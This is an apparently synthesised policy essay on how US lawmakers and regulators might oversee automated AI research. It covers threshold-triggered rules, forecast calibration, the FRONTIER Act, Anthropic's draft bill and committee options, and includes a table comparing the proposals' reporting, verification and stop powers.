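A standard can take effect after a specified event instead of on a fixed date. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Saif Khan (of the Institute for Progress, a think tank) and colleagues suggest setting thresholds at which automated research would probably pose severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain the policy's benefits would outweigh its costs, but they argue that it will be impossible without preparation.

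For example, drafters could write a rule in 2027 for any developer whose AI leads more than half of its research for two quarters in a row. Once a developer met that condition, it would need an outside examiner on site and a person's approval for each major training decision. The rule would be ready whether this happened in 2028 or 2035, but the drafters would still have to work out in advance which safeguards would help. A developer at 49 per cent would also have a reason to reclassify some of its work to stay below the threshold, so an auditor has to be able to check the measure.

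The EU code already allows ranges, which are more useful than single dates, partly because a regulator can score them over time. If a developer gives a range for each forecast and says it's 80 per cent confident in each one, about 16 of its first 20 ranges should contain the true result. If only ten do, the developer is overconfident, and drafters should treat its future ranges as too narrow. Drafters can also test a proposed rule against the fast and slow ends of a range and keep the parts that work at both.

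Comparing companies' forecasts would also help. If four developers expect slow automation and a fifth expects it within a year, the regulator knows whom to question. The comparison only works if all the companies measure the same thing, which is a good argument for ARI's uniform metrics. But frontier developers face similar commercial pressures and may use similar methods, so they could all make the same mistake. Outside forecasters have less at stake, but the Olympiad forecasts show that neutrality and a good general record don't make up for missing information. The regulator could give outside forecasters its annual combined figures, then compare their forecasts with the developers'.

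In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare for many possible futures instead of planning for only one. They recommend reporting duties, secure ways to share information, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They say the burden on companies would be negligible, which seems too optimistic given how strongly trade associations objected in 2024 to four filings a year. Definitions that are easy to update also bring back the risk of capture because, as Khan notes, a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. Public consultation guards against this but takes time.

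### What the next Congress could do

The filings ARI proposes would need an act of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in that month's elections. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but would struggle to survive a veto unless its sponsors weakened it considerably.

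Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". But he might not veto every reporting requirement. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has said the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. The task force's recommendations are due around February 1, 2027.

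The main bill so far is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the bill would require larger developers to publish risk assessments of their internal deployments every quarter. California requires similar summaries but keeps them confidential. The bill would also require the very largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier.

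| Proposal | Regular information | Who checks it | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | Quarterly filings on automated research | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Emergency order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Measurements of self-improvement, with no set schedule | Assessors certified by CAISI | None for CAISI |
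| FRONTIER Act, July version | Quarterly risk assessments of internal use | Licensed private verifiers, for the very largest developers | Emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Public reports on new models | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Court order, at the Commerce Department's request |

Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, likes that the bill doesn't write a single testing method into law. Verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved inadequate. Fathom still wants the government to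 have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

Much of the opposition has been to overriding state laws. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that an earlier draft of the package would have blocked state rules on model development for three years, and that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO were among those who scrutinised this. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, says private audits alone aren't enough and wants mandatory government review. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, warns that a shortage of licensed verifiers could keep new companies out. That seems unlikely for now, because only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier.

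The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first. Trahan has been reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws and would add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. These additions seem to be the closest thing in Congress to ARI's filings.

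Anthropic's draft bill has drawn harsher criticism. thezvi calls it unacceptable because it would override more state law than the FRONTIER Act while enforcing less. Bullock is less critical, but notes that it gives agencies almost no power to make rules, so Congress would have to do most of the updating as the technology changes. He also gives the best defence of this choice, which is that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse rulemaking powers. Anthropic says its proposals are sensible and that it has promoted them openly since June.

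Congress may also disagree about which committees should write the law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original package, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues for one joint committee to deal with automated research, but some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against a select panel to protect their own jurisdiction.

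Congressional committees can also subpoena information from companies, which doesn't require a new law and can't be vetoed by the president. Wiblin suggests asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to say under oath which models they are training and how much computing power they are using. The 2024 reporting rule would have collected much the same information every quarter. Answers from a single hearing would soon be out of date, but Congress could have them within months. Congress could also put money for CAISI into a bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year, more than eight times the centre's current budget.
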